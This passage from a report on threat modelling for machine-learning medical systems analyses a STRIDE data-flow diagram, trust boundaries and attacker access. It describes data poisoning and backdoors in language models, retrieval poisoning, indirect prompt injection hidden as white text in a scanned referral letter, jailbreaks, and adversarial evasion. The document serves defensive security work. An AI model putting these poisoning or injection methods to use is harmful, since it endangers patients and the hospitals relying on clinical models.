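The most useful part of the study for threat modelling concerns the phone. An attacker who can read a patient's meal times there and also alter the sensor's readings can use the meal times to choose false values that the model will accept. A conventional assessment would probably treat read-only access to meal times as a minor privacy problem, and a team that assessed the phone and the sensor separately would be likely to miss the combined attack.

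Attackers may have many such entry points. Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 of the 521 machine-learning devices the FDA had approved by late 2022. For nine of the 20, they list a known weakness in a camera, scanner or monitor that works with the device. One of the nine screens for diabetic eye disease using images from a retinal camera sold with a Windows 7 computer.

### Attacks without an intrusion

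In both chains the attacker starts outside and has to get in. Other attackers are already inside, and some never need to be.

Language models learn largely from text that anybody can publish. In a 2025 study, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that even a small amount could produce a harmful model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the amount as 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language tests stayed the same, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have noticed the change. Because the attack was simulated, the study did not test whether an attacker could get false web pages past the people who collect and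 filter training text.

That step may not be very hard either. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes an attack that could poison about 40,000 of the 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, a public dataset, for around $60. That is 0.01% of the dataset. LAION-400M is a list of web addresses, so someone who buys an expired address can change what later users download from it. The same survey reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

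*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often start from language models that other groups have trained and shared. If such a model was trained on poisoned web pages, they could affect a hospital that has never collected any web text itself. A hospital that trains a small model only on its own records avoids this risk.

Many medical assistants also look up documents before they answer. In one experiment in the 2026 survey, attacks using five malicious documents per question succeeded more than 90% of the time. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025) warns of the same danger for medical systems that retrieve both text and images. Whether the attacker has to break in depends on where the documents are. Anyone can put up a web page, but the hospital's own treatment guidelines should be harder to change. In a case between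 these two, a patient could bring a referral letter containing an instruction in white text, and the receptionist would scan the letter in without seeing the instruction.

Some attackers need only ordinary user access. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, point out that an attacker can query a public model "as a legitimate user". This is enough for many attempts at model extraction or membership inference, and for trying a jailbreak. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* mentions Reddit users who wrote prompts that bypassed the safeguards of commercial models.

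Public evidence about clinical assistants already in use is limited. It includes the news report of simple jailbreaks that Chang and colleagues cite. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) draws on online discussions in which people worried that prompts could override an assistant's safeguards or change its clinical advice. One person complained that the system could not distinguish "a good-faith honest user" from a dishonest one. These people were expressing worries rather than reporting incidents, but the attack they described would not require a prior intrusion.

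Patients control some of their own data. They report symptoms, wear sensors, and sometimes carry scans between clinics on a DVD. Mirsky and colleagues imagine someone who buys disability insurance, fakes a car accident, and adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan. They expect most attackers to change scans over the network, but a patient with a DVD could do so at home.

Clinicians have still more access, and some have a financial reason to misuse it. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2019 that changes to an input too small for a clinician to notice could fool medical models in several fields. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) links their work to insurance fraud, where a model might wrongly approve a false claim. If an insurer's model decides whether a scan justifies an operation, the surgeon's office could submit an altered scan without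 breaking into any of the insurer's systems, because it already supplies the scans.

The financial motive is clear. Chang and colleagues cite a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over healthcare fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. But Chang and colleagues don't say that any of them tried to fool a model, which is much harder than billing for treatment that never took place.

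The staff who prepare the data and train the model could poison it with their ordinary logins. Two of the four experts who reviewed Jaal and Bahsi's threat list asked for more on insiders or rogue employees. Jaal and Bahsi replied that such threats are not specific to machine learning, but accepted that they could reconsider them for the machine-learning parts of the system. They probably should. A data scientist who mislabels a few hundred scans on purpose is an insider carrying out an AI-specific attack, and no conventional attack has to come first. (A data scientist who borrows a colleague's password to do it has committed an intrusion, if a small one.)

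Finally, the attack may reach the hospital inside a product. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who distributes a model with a hidden backdoor through a compromised repository, "without ever touching hospital infrastructure". Somebody probably broke into the repository, but they did so on another organisation's computers, where the hospital could neither prevent nor see it. If the supplier itself is dishonest, there may be no break-in.

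### Who already has the access

The table sorts these cases by the access each person has before the attack begins.

| Who | Access they already have | What they could do with it | Is an intrusion necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page | Text that developers collect or an assistant looks up | Poisoning, indirect prompt injection | No |
| User of a public assistant | Queries and answers | Direct prompt injection, model extraction, membership inference | No, unless limits on queries get in the way |
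| Patient | Their own symptoms, readings and sometimes scans | Evasion, or poisoning if the hospital later trains on the data | No |
| Clinician | Patients' data and the model's answers | Evasion, for example to support a claim | No |
| Data scientist | Training data and the model | Poisoning, altering the model | No, within their own permissions |
| Supplier or cloud provider | The model, and sometimes patients' data | Backdoors, copying private data | Not into the hospital |
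| Outsider | Only what is public | Any of these attacks, with the right access | Usually, if the hospital keeps the model and its data private |

The same type of attack can appear in several rows. A patient who alters their own scan and a stranger who alters it from the waiting room are both attempting evasion, but only the stranger has to break into the system. Whether evasion, or any other type of attack, needs a prior intrusion therefore depends on who is attacking and how the hospital has set up its system.

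### What attackers have done so far

It would help to know how often each of these happens, and there is plenty of evidence for conventional attacks on hospitals. Rahi and colleagues cite 1,710 security incidents recorded by the US health department in the year to October 2024. One break-in that year, at the payments company Change Healthcare, affected 192.7 million people.

Rahi and colleagues' own study covers 2017 to 2024, despite its title, and counts techniques rather than incidents. They collected 1,214 records of the techniques used by 44 groups, malware families and campaigns known to have targeted healthcare. Twelve of the 44 logged in with valid accounts, which leaves almost the same traces as normal staff activity. The most common category was hiding from detection, but its exact share is uncertain because the paper gives 15–20% of the records in one place and more than a quarter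 in another. They also report that techniques for getting in fell to zero, but warn that this may only reflect what investigators manage to document.

None of the records describes an attack on a clinical AI system. Rahi and colleagues connect the records to such attacks by matching techniques on a list of conventional attacks to those on a list of attacks on AI. MITRE, which publishes both lists, had already made 33 of the matches, and Rahi and colleagues inferred the rest. The matches support the idea that people who break into hospital systems could reach the AI models there, but they can't show how many attacks on models begin with a break-in.

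Attacks on AI are much less well documented. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked how closely research on adversarial machine learning matches what attackers do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and, as Apruzzese reported in a talk, found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They concluded that real attackers use simple tactics, such as the cropped and blurred images they found when examining a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this conclusion for software that detects network intrusions, and adds that outsiders cannot normally query such software.

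Later collections are bigger but still rely heavily on research. Foundjem and colleagues gathered 93 threats to machine-learning systems, 55 from academic papers, 26 from MITRE's catalogue of AI attacks and 12 from the incident database. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed the MITRE catalogue's case studies and other supposedly real-world attacks, and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, so it was unclear who would want to carry out such attacks for real.

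Attackers' preference for simple tactics only partly supports the argument that AI-specific attacks depend on a prior intrusion. An attacker who prefers easy methods will probably steal a password before calculating changes to 50,000 pixels. But once inside the hospital, the same attacker may find it easier to steal records or demand a ransom than to attack the model. And where an assistant is open to the public, typing a misleading prompt is easier still.

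Chang and colleagues instead asked 106 American healthcare workers to rate how feasible various abilities were for different attackers. The table gives some of the average ratings, where a higher number means more feasible.

| Ability | Patient | Healthcare practitioner | Cloud provider | Cybercriminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach or change training data | 2.19 | 4.78 | 4.92 | 5.14 |
| Change the data a model receives | 2.40 | 4.58 | 4.53 | 5.18 |
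| Get recommendations from the model | 4.93 | 5.65 | 4.75 | 5.32 |

The respondents rated criminals as the most able to change data, which is consistent with an outsider breaking in. But they rated practitioners and cloud providers almost as highly, and both already have access. They thought patients could do little to change the data but were almost as able as criminals to get answers from a model, which is all that some attacks require.

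These ratings are opinions from people who were not especially expert. Chang and colleagues recruited the respondents online, including 26 nurses and 13 doctors but only one IT administrator. A nurse may know who can open a patient's record without knowing who can access a training set. The low ratings for patients may also reflect measurements taken in hospital more than the symptoms and readings patients send from home.

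Breaking into networks is getting cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026, but said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

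### Why a weaker claim is enough

Some AI-specific attacks, such as those that use poisoned web pages, misleading prompts or dishonest insiders, do not need a conventional attack first. Jaal and Bahsi's claim that "most attack campaigns" do need one could be true, but nobody has recorded enough attacks on medical models to check. An attacker who lacks the access an attack requires must get it somehow, and if a hospital keeps its model and data private, that will usually mean an intrusion.

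A combined threat model is justified even if only some important attacks involve both conventional and AI-specific steps, as several plausible ones do in the system Jaal describes. A security specialist working alone might trace an attacker as far as the training data and record only a breach of privacy. A machine-learning specialist might assume, as most of the experiments do, that the attacker already controls the data, and never ask how they gained that control. Neither would see that a second login check on the data store could prevent the poisoning.

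The strong claim, that every AI-specific attack depends on a prior intrusion, would weaken the case for a combined threat model. If it were true, a hospital could in principle ignore the AI-specific threats and spend everything on keeping intruders out. It has to list those threats partly because some attackers don't need to break in.

Conventional security can also help when there has been no intrusion. A hospital can limit how many questions each user may ask, and keep a log of who changed which labels. It could also require outside scans to carry a digital signature from the clinic that made them, which would expose the patient who had edited the DVD at home.

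## The conceptual design stage and the case for starting there

At the conceptual design stage, a team has decided what a system is for and roughly how it will work, but hasn't built it. For a hospital that wants a model to predict heart disease, the decisions might fit on two pages. Cardiologists will use the predictions. A central system will pass data from home sensors and patients' records to the model, which the hospital will train itself. These decisions are enough to draw a data flow diagram and look for threats in it with STRIDE. Jaal and Bahsi note that the diagram's level of detail may depend on what information the team has.

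At this stage, nobody has chosen the database software, let alone the version, so nobody can look up its known vulnerabilities. The network staff haven't written the firewall rules. The model doesn't exist yet either, so the team can't know how accurate it will be or how it will behave if someone tampers with its inputs.

### What the team can and cannot work out

These gaps rule out attack graphs built from deployment data. An attack graph maps the routes an attacker could take through a network. The software that usually draws it needs a list of machines, the known vulnerabilities on each, and the rules about which machines may connect. Suppose the ward computer has a flaw that lets an outsider run programs on it, and the firewall lets it connect to a training server with a similar flaw. The software draws an arrow from one to the other, then looks for the next machine the attacker could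 reach. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* points out that these details are often available only late in development or after deployment. If a team made them up earlier, the graph would be precise but might describe a network that is never built.

Tests on the model also have to wait. The team could try evasion or membership inference attacks on a similar published model, but a model trained on other patients' data might behave quite differently.

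Some details may be available earlier than this suggests, because a team often knows which products its device will have to work with. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, give the example of a company whose device will use other manufacturers' cameras. While still designing the device, the company can look up known vulnerabilities in the compatible cameras, then add safeguards or tell customers which cameras to avoid. The search would probably find something, since about 53% of connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities, according to an FBI notice they cite.

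Where a fact is missing, the team can make a cautious assumption and write it down. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data crossing it. The team can then conclude, without knowing the firewall rules, that the central system must check where each reading came from. The team can also decide who may change a training label and what clinicians will do if the model stops working. It can draw attack trees, because their steps can be written in ordinary words, and estimate scores for them from comparable weaknesses.

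### Three choices to make early

Some decisions at this stage add or remove whole groups of threats, and are hard to reverse later.

One decision at the conceptual design stage is whether to train the model in-house. A hospital that does so has to protect the training data and the training process from poisoning. If it buys a model instead, the supplier takes over that job, but relying on a supplier adds supply-chain and privacy threats.

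One question at this stage is whether to train a language model on patient records. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* describes a poisoning attack that requires both a model trained on sensitive patient records and an exposed way to reach it. A hospital that keeps those records out of the training data blocks this attack, even if someone later leaves the model exposed.

A hospital that buys a model has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. In draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers which dataset any pre-trained model learned from and how they obtained the model. A hospital can ask its supplier the same questions. If the hospital decides two years later to train its own model instead, it will have to collect and label data, find people to train the model, and test it before clinicians can rely on it.

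The team also has to decide whether the model will retrain on live patient data. If the model never changes after release, a patient who sends false readings from home can affect only their own predictions. If the hospital retrains it every month on unchecked incoming data, the same readings can affect other patients, and anyone who can supply readings can attempt poisoning. But retraining helps the model keep up with changes in patients and equipment. A compromise is to retrain twice a year on data that someone has checked.

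Retraining is much safer if the hospital keeps good records from the start. Suppose it discovers in December that an attacker has been sending false readings through one brand of sensor since March. If it has recorded the source of every reading and which readings were used to train each version of the model, it can return to the February version and retrain without the false readings. Without these records, it may be unable to tell which readings are false or which versions were trained on them, and by December it is too late to start keeping records.

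FDA encourages manufacturers considering models that update automatically to discuss them with the agency early in development. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans for model changes that a manufacturer and the agency agree on in advance.

The third choice is who may query the model. If the hospital opens it to patients through an app, thousands of people can attempt model extraction or membership inference without breaking in. If it is a language model, they can also attempt prompt injection.

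Query limits help, but how much they help depends on other decisions. Suppose each account can send 20 queries a day and an attacker needs 10,000 answers to make a good copy of the model. This would take 500 days with one account but only 10 days with 50. The limit is therefore much stronger if people must prove their identity before opening an account.

The hospital can also make the model's answers less informative, for example by returning "high risk" instead of a probability of 0.8731. This is easy before anyone uses the model, but once the app and three other clinics' systems rely on the exact number, the hospital has to get all of them changed too. It also can't recover a copy of the model that someone has already made.

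### Do early fixes cost less?

People often recommend early threat modelling to save money. Jaal and Bahsi write that removing vulnerabilities at the earliest possible stage reduces the cost of security work, but cite no evidence. Mitra and colleagues also list lower costs after release among the benefits of assessing a device before it goes on sale. The FDA is more cautious, saying that security testing early in development can prevent a redesign.

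The usual argument for starting at the conceptual design stage goes back to Barry Boehm, an American software engineer. In a 1976 article and the 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, Boehm collected figures from large projects at companies including IBM and TRW. Fixing a mistake in the requirements after the software was in use could cost about 100 times as much as fixing it while the team was still writing them. People have often repeated the figure without saying what kind of project it came from. In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems.

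It is hard to compare fairly how long mistakes take to fix early versus late in development, because each mistake is fixed only once. A mistake that survives until release may be a subtle one that would have taken a long time to fix at any stage.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested the rule on a much larger scale in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017). They used records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014, including how long developers spent fixing problems and at what stage. They found no consistent or substantial increase in the time it took to fix problems that teams got to later. They suggested that the effect might be a relic of older projects that now appears only in some kinds of work.

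This is good evidence against a general rule, but it doesn't settle the question for medical AI. The teams all used a development method with careful planning and early reviews, which may have kept the effort of late fixes low. The study also measured developers' effort, which doesn't include the cost of recalling a device or the harm to a patient.

The argument still makes sense for architectural decisions, because other parts of the system depend on them. If a developer forgets to make the program reject blood-sugar readings below zero, the fix is a line or two of code that takes about as long to write late in the project as early on. But if the team decides after launch that every reading needs a digital signature, it has to change the sensor software, the phone app and the central system, and may have to replace sensors that patients are already wearing.

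A late change to a regulated device may also require another application. FDA says that new connectivity features, or changes to authentication, encryption or the update process, may affect cybersecurity and may require one. Boehm and Basili argued that good design can keep most fixes cheap, even in large critical systems, by confining them to small, self-contained parts.

None of this gives a ratio that a hospital could use in a budget. Early work can also be wasted, for instance if the team spends a week on threats to a chatbot that the hospital then drops. It therefore makes sense to keep the first threat model short and spend most of the time on decisions that would be hard to reverse.

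### What regulators ask for

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA's cybersecurity guidance explains how to meet these requirements and treats even a USB port as a possible internet connection. For AI devices, FDA has issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

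Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body before sale. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American advisory council of almost 500 healthcare organisations, publishes voluntary guidance.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Does it name AI-specific threats? | When must a threat model exist? |
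|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Law, in force since March 2023 | No | It requires security information with the application, but not a threat model by name |
| FDA's cybersecurity guidance | Final, but not binding | Not in its main text | FDA recommends work throughout design, and documents with the application |
| FDA's guidance on AI devices | Draft | Yes | It covers what to submit with the application |
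| Article 15 of the AI Act | Law, but not yet applicable to medical devices | Yes | The Act requires risk management throughout the life of the system, but not a threat model by name |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide | Published, voluntary | Yes | No legal deadline |

Section 524B requires a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after release, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of the device's software components. In its guidance, FDA also asks for a threat model that covers the whole system, including the supply chain, maintenance and disposal, and states its assumptions. A manufacturer may use another approach if it satisfies the law. But if the evidence of security is inadequate, FDA can find that a new device is not equivalent to one already on the market, which blocks the usual route to approval.

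The main text of that guidance mentions AI only once, to say that its general security objectives apply to AI devices too. The draft on AI devices is much more specific. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it asks manufacturers of cyber devices to address data poisoning, model inversion and stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. (The last three can also happen without an attacker.)

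FDA published the draft in January 2025 and put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the final version is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI and issued a discussion paper on that subject in August (FDA, 2026).

Manufacturers would be unwise to wait for the final version. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA's questions about matters such as data poisoning, even for some products that don't connect to the internet. The firm sees only its own clients' applications, but its account suggests reviewers are already asking about the threats in the draft.

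Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. When the Act was still a proposal, Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen (2022), in *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, contrasted its explicit mention of cybersecurity with the practice of leaving cybersecurity to guidance.

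The timetable for medical devices is less clear. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these requirements to them from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028. The following month it proposed a change that would stop most of the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. A manufacturer should check the status of both proposals before planning around either date.

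According to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026), the Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide covers data poisoning, model drift and adversarial attacks. In *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025), the council also announced a separate publication on secure design, planned for 2026. The clearest official statement on when to do threat modelling is in guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published jointly with other governments' agencies. It places threat modelling in the "Plan & Design" stage, before anyone collects data.

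It is hard to tell how many manufacturers do this. Mitra and colleagues examined the public summaries of AI devices on FDA's list, using data up to April 2025. For over 65% of the devices, the summary either gave no method of security assessment or described one that they considered inadequate. A manufacturer may have done an assessment and left it out of the summary, so the share of devices that went without one is unknown. No summary from before 2014 mentioned security, but mentions had become more common in recent ones.

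### When to revise the threat model

An early threat model goes out of date as the team replaces assumptions with real components. Its diagram may show one database where the hospital ends up with two, or leave out the remote connection that a supplier uses for repairs. After release, researchers find new vulnerabilities and attacks, and users find new ways to use the system. The FDA also expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit as a device ages.

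The FDA recommends updating the threat model when new threats, vulnerabilities, assets or harmful effects are discovered, during development or after release. It also recommends regular security testing after release, for example once a year. If some hospitals haven't installed the latest update, the manufacturer has to assess the older versions as well.

FDA says that changing an algorithm is unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the architecture, software structure and connections stay the same. This is reasonable for most software, but someone could take it to cover a retrained model. Retraining may change only the model's parameters, and poisoning works by changing those parameters, so the system diagram would look the same before and after the attack. FDA does say that it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but a team shouldn't rely on a reviewer to notice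 a poisoned model.

The table turns these points into a working list of events that should send a team back to its threat model.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The team chooses a component or changes its version | Known vulnerabilities, and how long the supplier will support it |
| The hospital adds a source of training data | Who can add or change records, and whether anyone checks them |
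| The hospital retrains the model | Which records went in, and whether results changed for any group of patients |
| New people or programs can query the model | Query limits, the detail in the answers, and what an attacker could learn from them |
| A supplier changes a model it runs for the hospital | Earlier test results, and any assumptions about the old model |
| Someone publishes a new attack or reports an incident | Any threat the team had ruled out as impractical |

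A hospital may not know that a supplier has changed its model unless the contract requires notice. The team can make the threat model easier to revise by noting why it ruled out each threat. For example, if the team writes "Patients cannot query the model" beside the threats it ruled out for that reason, whoever later adds a patient app can see which ones to reconsider.

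## Drawing the system: where the model goes and where trust ends

Jaal and Bahsi's diagram of their remote-monitoring service has two external entities, ten processes, two data stores, twenty-five data flows and six trust boundaries. It is easiest to follow from the patient's end.

The patient is an external entity. The three sensors, their controller and the smartphone app all run software, so each is a process. At the hospital, the central healthcare system is the sixth process and its database is a data store. The second external entity is the doctor, who represents all medical staff.

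The other four processes handle machine learning: data engineering (which covers the data processing stage), model training, model tuning and performance monitoring. The model registry is the second data store. Nine of the data flows connect these parts with each other or with the central system. The other sixteen carry data such as readings, settings, logins and medical records.

There are six trust boundaries: one around the sensors and their controller, one around the patient and the app, and one each around the doctor, data processing, model development and model operation. In Jaal's description, the central healthcare system is outside all six. That seems right, because patients and doctors both connect to it and an attacker might take it over through those connections. The machine-learning parts should therefore not trust it automatically.

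### One reading and one batch of records

Suppose the blood-sugar sensor measures 250 mg/dL. The reading goes through the controller and the phone to the central system, which stores it and includes it in a query to the registry when the doctor wants a prediction. Jaal trusts the first step, from sensor to controller. The transfers to the phone, to the central system, to and from the registry, and to the doctor are untrusted.

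Training records take another route. The central system sends the raw records of, say, 5,000 patients to data engineering, and the labelled records go on to training. The trained model goes to tuning and then to the registry. Data engineering also sends test cases to performance monitoring. The table shows all nine machine-learning flows.

| Data flow | From | To | Does it cross a boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
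| Raw data | Central healthcare system | Data engineering | Yes |
| Labelled training data | Data engineering | Model training | Yes |
| Trained model | Model training | Model tuning | No |
| Final model | Model tuning | Model registry | Yes |
| Performance validation data | Data engineering | Performance monitoring | Yes |
| Maintenance query | Performance monitoring | Model registry | No |
| Maintenance prediction | Model registry | Performance monitoring | No |
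| Query | Central healthcare system | Model registry | Yes |
| Prediction | Model registry | Central healthcare system | Yes |

The diagram shows the training data only as a flow. In practice the data are also stored, perhaps for months, and a team that sees only an arrow may think about interception and forget to ask who can edit the files. Jaal and Bahsi say a more detailed diagram could include a database for raw data. They also point out that data engineering software often lets human experts label the records, which gives attackers another way in. They left out both the database and the labelling to keep the case study simple.

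A hospital should probably include the training data in its diagram. Microsoft asks whether a model learns from data supplied by users, and on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack interprets this as asking whether the team's diagram includes the training data. The hospital's diagram should also show the people who label the data and train the model. The only external entities in Jaal and Bahsi's diagram are patients and doctors, so a dishonest data scientist does not appear in it.

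### Why the choice of symbol matters

The symbol a team gives to each part determines which threats the team looks for. Jaal and Bahsi use the version of STRIDE from Shostack's 2014 book, in which each symbol has a fixed set of threat types.

| Symbol | Threat types the team considers | Threat types the team skips |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
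| Process | All six | None |
| Data store | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Spoofing, repudiation, elevation of privilege |

The short list for external entities makes more sense for people than for a model that the hospital runs itself. A hospital can check patients' identities and record what they did, but it can't do much about someone tampering with a patient.

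In *Threat Modeling for Mobile Health Systems*, Cagnazzo, Hertlein and colleagues (2018) drew the AI part of a prototype health system as a single external entity. Jaal and Bahsi object that this choice leaves tampering and information disclosure out of the analysis. A team working from the diagram would have no reason to consider that someone might replace or copy the model. The objection is correct, although Cagnazzo and colleagues were mainly interested in authentication and encryption for devices with little computing power.

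Alatwi and Morisset (2022), in *Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied software that watches a network for intruders. According to Jaal and Bahsi, they drew data preparation and training as processes but the finished model as an external entity. Applying STRIDE to that diagram would cover tampering during training but not after the model went into use. This probably had a limited effect on their analysis, because they looked for attacks on machine learning with attack trees, which don't depend on the diagram's symbols. However, they used STRIDE for conventional threats, which under Jaal's rule include replacing the model file.

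In 2020, Wilhjelm and Younis drew the model as a process, so all six threat types applied to it. Their model came from a third party, and outside users sent it queries. Jaal and Bahsi object that this one process represents both the application software and the store that holds the model. An attacker who copies the model from a disk and one who crashes the program with strange inputs are then attacking the same shape on the diagram, and an analyst can easily think of one attack and forget the other.

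A team can also avoid the problem of symbols by starting from assets, such as the training set or the trained model, as Mauri and Damiani (2022) do in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*. For each asset, the team asks what it is for, what it must not do and how it could fail, and then matches the failures to threats. The team examines a training set the same way whether it is on a disk or crossing a network. Jaal and Bahsi think this method is too complex for security staff who don't know the safety engineering it comes from, and they find its link to the diagram unclear. A team could still use the questions without adopting the rest of the method.

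### Is a model registry really a data store?

Jaal and Bahsi modelled the registry as a data store because it behaves much like a database. It answers requests from other parts of the system, doesn't usually start connections and has no direct contact with patients or doctors. This is clearly better than treating it as an external entity, because the team now considers attackers who replace, alter or copy the model, or make it unavailable.

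When a doctor asks a database for yesterday's blood-sugar reading, the database only has to look it up, but a prediction doesn't exist until a program calculates it. MITRE and MDIC treat even the small programs stored inside databases as processes, so the program that calculates a prediction should count as one too. Jaal admits that, for this reason, the registry is not a normal data store, but argues that the data store symbol still fits best because it covers both holding the model and answering queries.

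Nagaraja and Bahsi had to make the same choice for a language model, and classed it as a process after considering what it does, how much control the hospital has over it and how it fits in with the other parts of the system. The model works on users' questions, helps plan how to answer them, and exchanges messages with a planning program until the answer is good enough.

They also compared the threats that each symbol would bring in. If they had drawn the model as a data store, they would not have checked it for spoofing or elevation of privilege, and they wanted to check for both. An attacker could pretend to be the planning program and send the model malicious prompts. If someone set the access controls wrongly, the model could gain access to patient data or trigger actions that its designers never intended.

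Jaal and Bahsi's model only returns predictions, so an attacker has fewer capabilities to abuse, but the two missing threat types still matter. An attacker could trick the central system into sending its queries to a fake registry, then collect the patients' data and send back any diagnosis. Jaal and Bahsi would probably catch much of this because they check the query and prediction flows for tampering and disclosure.

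Elevation of privilege is easier to miss, because people may think of the registry as storage and not consider what happens when a program loads a model file. Some model files can contain code that runs on loading, with all of that program's permissions. A malicious file could therefore give an attacker control of the computer as well as the predictions.

The simplest solution is to draw the registry as a data store and a prediction service as a process that loads the model from it. This adds an arrow from the registry to the service, which is useful because the two can hold different versions of the model. The registry might hold the approved version while the service is still running last month's, or a version that an attacker loaded directly into its memory. Checking the stored file would not reveal either problem. One of the experts who reviewed the diagram also suggested splitting the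 registry, but to separate the current model from older ones.

### How Jaal and Bahsi placed the boundaries

Jaal and Bahsi place boundaries according to what an attacker could reach. For instance, if a stranger could get into the area where the controller and the phone communicate wirelessly, a boundary belongs between the two. Placement matters because they look for threats only in flows that cross a boundary and in the parts at either end, and assume everything else is secure.

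Data processing has its own trust boundary partly because its records come from the central system, which an attacker may already control. It also passes labelled data to training, which a different team may handle. Labels are an obvious target for anyone who wants to poison the model, so Jaal and Bahsi treat that transfer as untrusted.

The model development boundary contains training and tuning. An attacker could copy or change the final model on its way to the registry, so the hospital has to check it on arrival. The model operation boundary contains the registry and performance monitoring, separating them from the user-facing central system and from data engineering, which supplies the test cases. If an attacker altered those cases, a good model could look bad, and the hospital might waste weeks retraining it.

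Other teams could reasonably draw the boundaries elsewhere, and MITRE and MDIC say there is no single correct answer. A team could put a boundary around every component, but a large system would then have too many flows to examine. In their ankle-monitor example, MITRE and MDIC separate what the manufacturer controls from what it doesn't.

They also suggest adding a boundary wherever the team starts to worry about how a fault in one part could affect another. A more detailed drawing of the ankle monitor puts the Bluetooth connection and the core operating system in different zones, which leads the team to ask what the monitor will do if the Bluetooth software crashes. An attacker can also cross a boundary where the drawing shows no arrow, for example by plugging a keyboard into a server.

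### Is everything inside a boundary safe?

Jaal and Bahsi's weakest assumption is that the transfer from training to tuning is safe. The paper says that organisational procedures can protect it, and the thesis adds, citing the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that the two processes face the same threats. But facing the same threats doesn't make the transfer between them safe. Jaal and Bahsi distrust the transfer from data engineering to training because different teams may handle the two processes. They separated training from tuning for the same reason, which is grounds for distrusting that transfer too.

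If the training team leaves the model on a shared drive for the tuning team to collect, an attacker with access to the drive can replace the model with a backdoored version. The tuning team then tunes the attacker's version and sends it to the registry, where the hospital checks that the file is the one the tuning team sent. The file passes this check, so the backdoored model goes into use. A second check, between training and tuning, would catch the swap.

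The case for trusting the sensors is also weak. They communicate over a body area network, which links devices worn by one person. Jaal says this can be a secure environment and cites a proposal by Poon and colleagues for sensors to recognise each other by the time between heartbeats, which any suitable sensor on the same body can measure. But a hospital would have to find out whether the sensors it buys use this method.

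Even then, the heartbeats would show only that the sensors are on the same body, and a patient who wanted false readings could strap all of them to somebody else. Mauri and Damiani warn that people can fool a model that relies on sensors by changing what the sensors measure, for example by wearing specially made glasses to evade a face-recognition camera. The US health department (HHS) briefing *Threat Modeling for Mobile Health Systems* (2020) lists fake medical devices that send incorrect data to a patient's phone, and rates the impact as high. In Jaal and Bahsi's system, the sensors exchange data only with the controller, inside the same boundary, so their method excludes the sensors from the search for threats.

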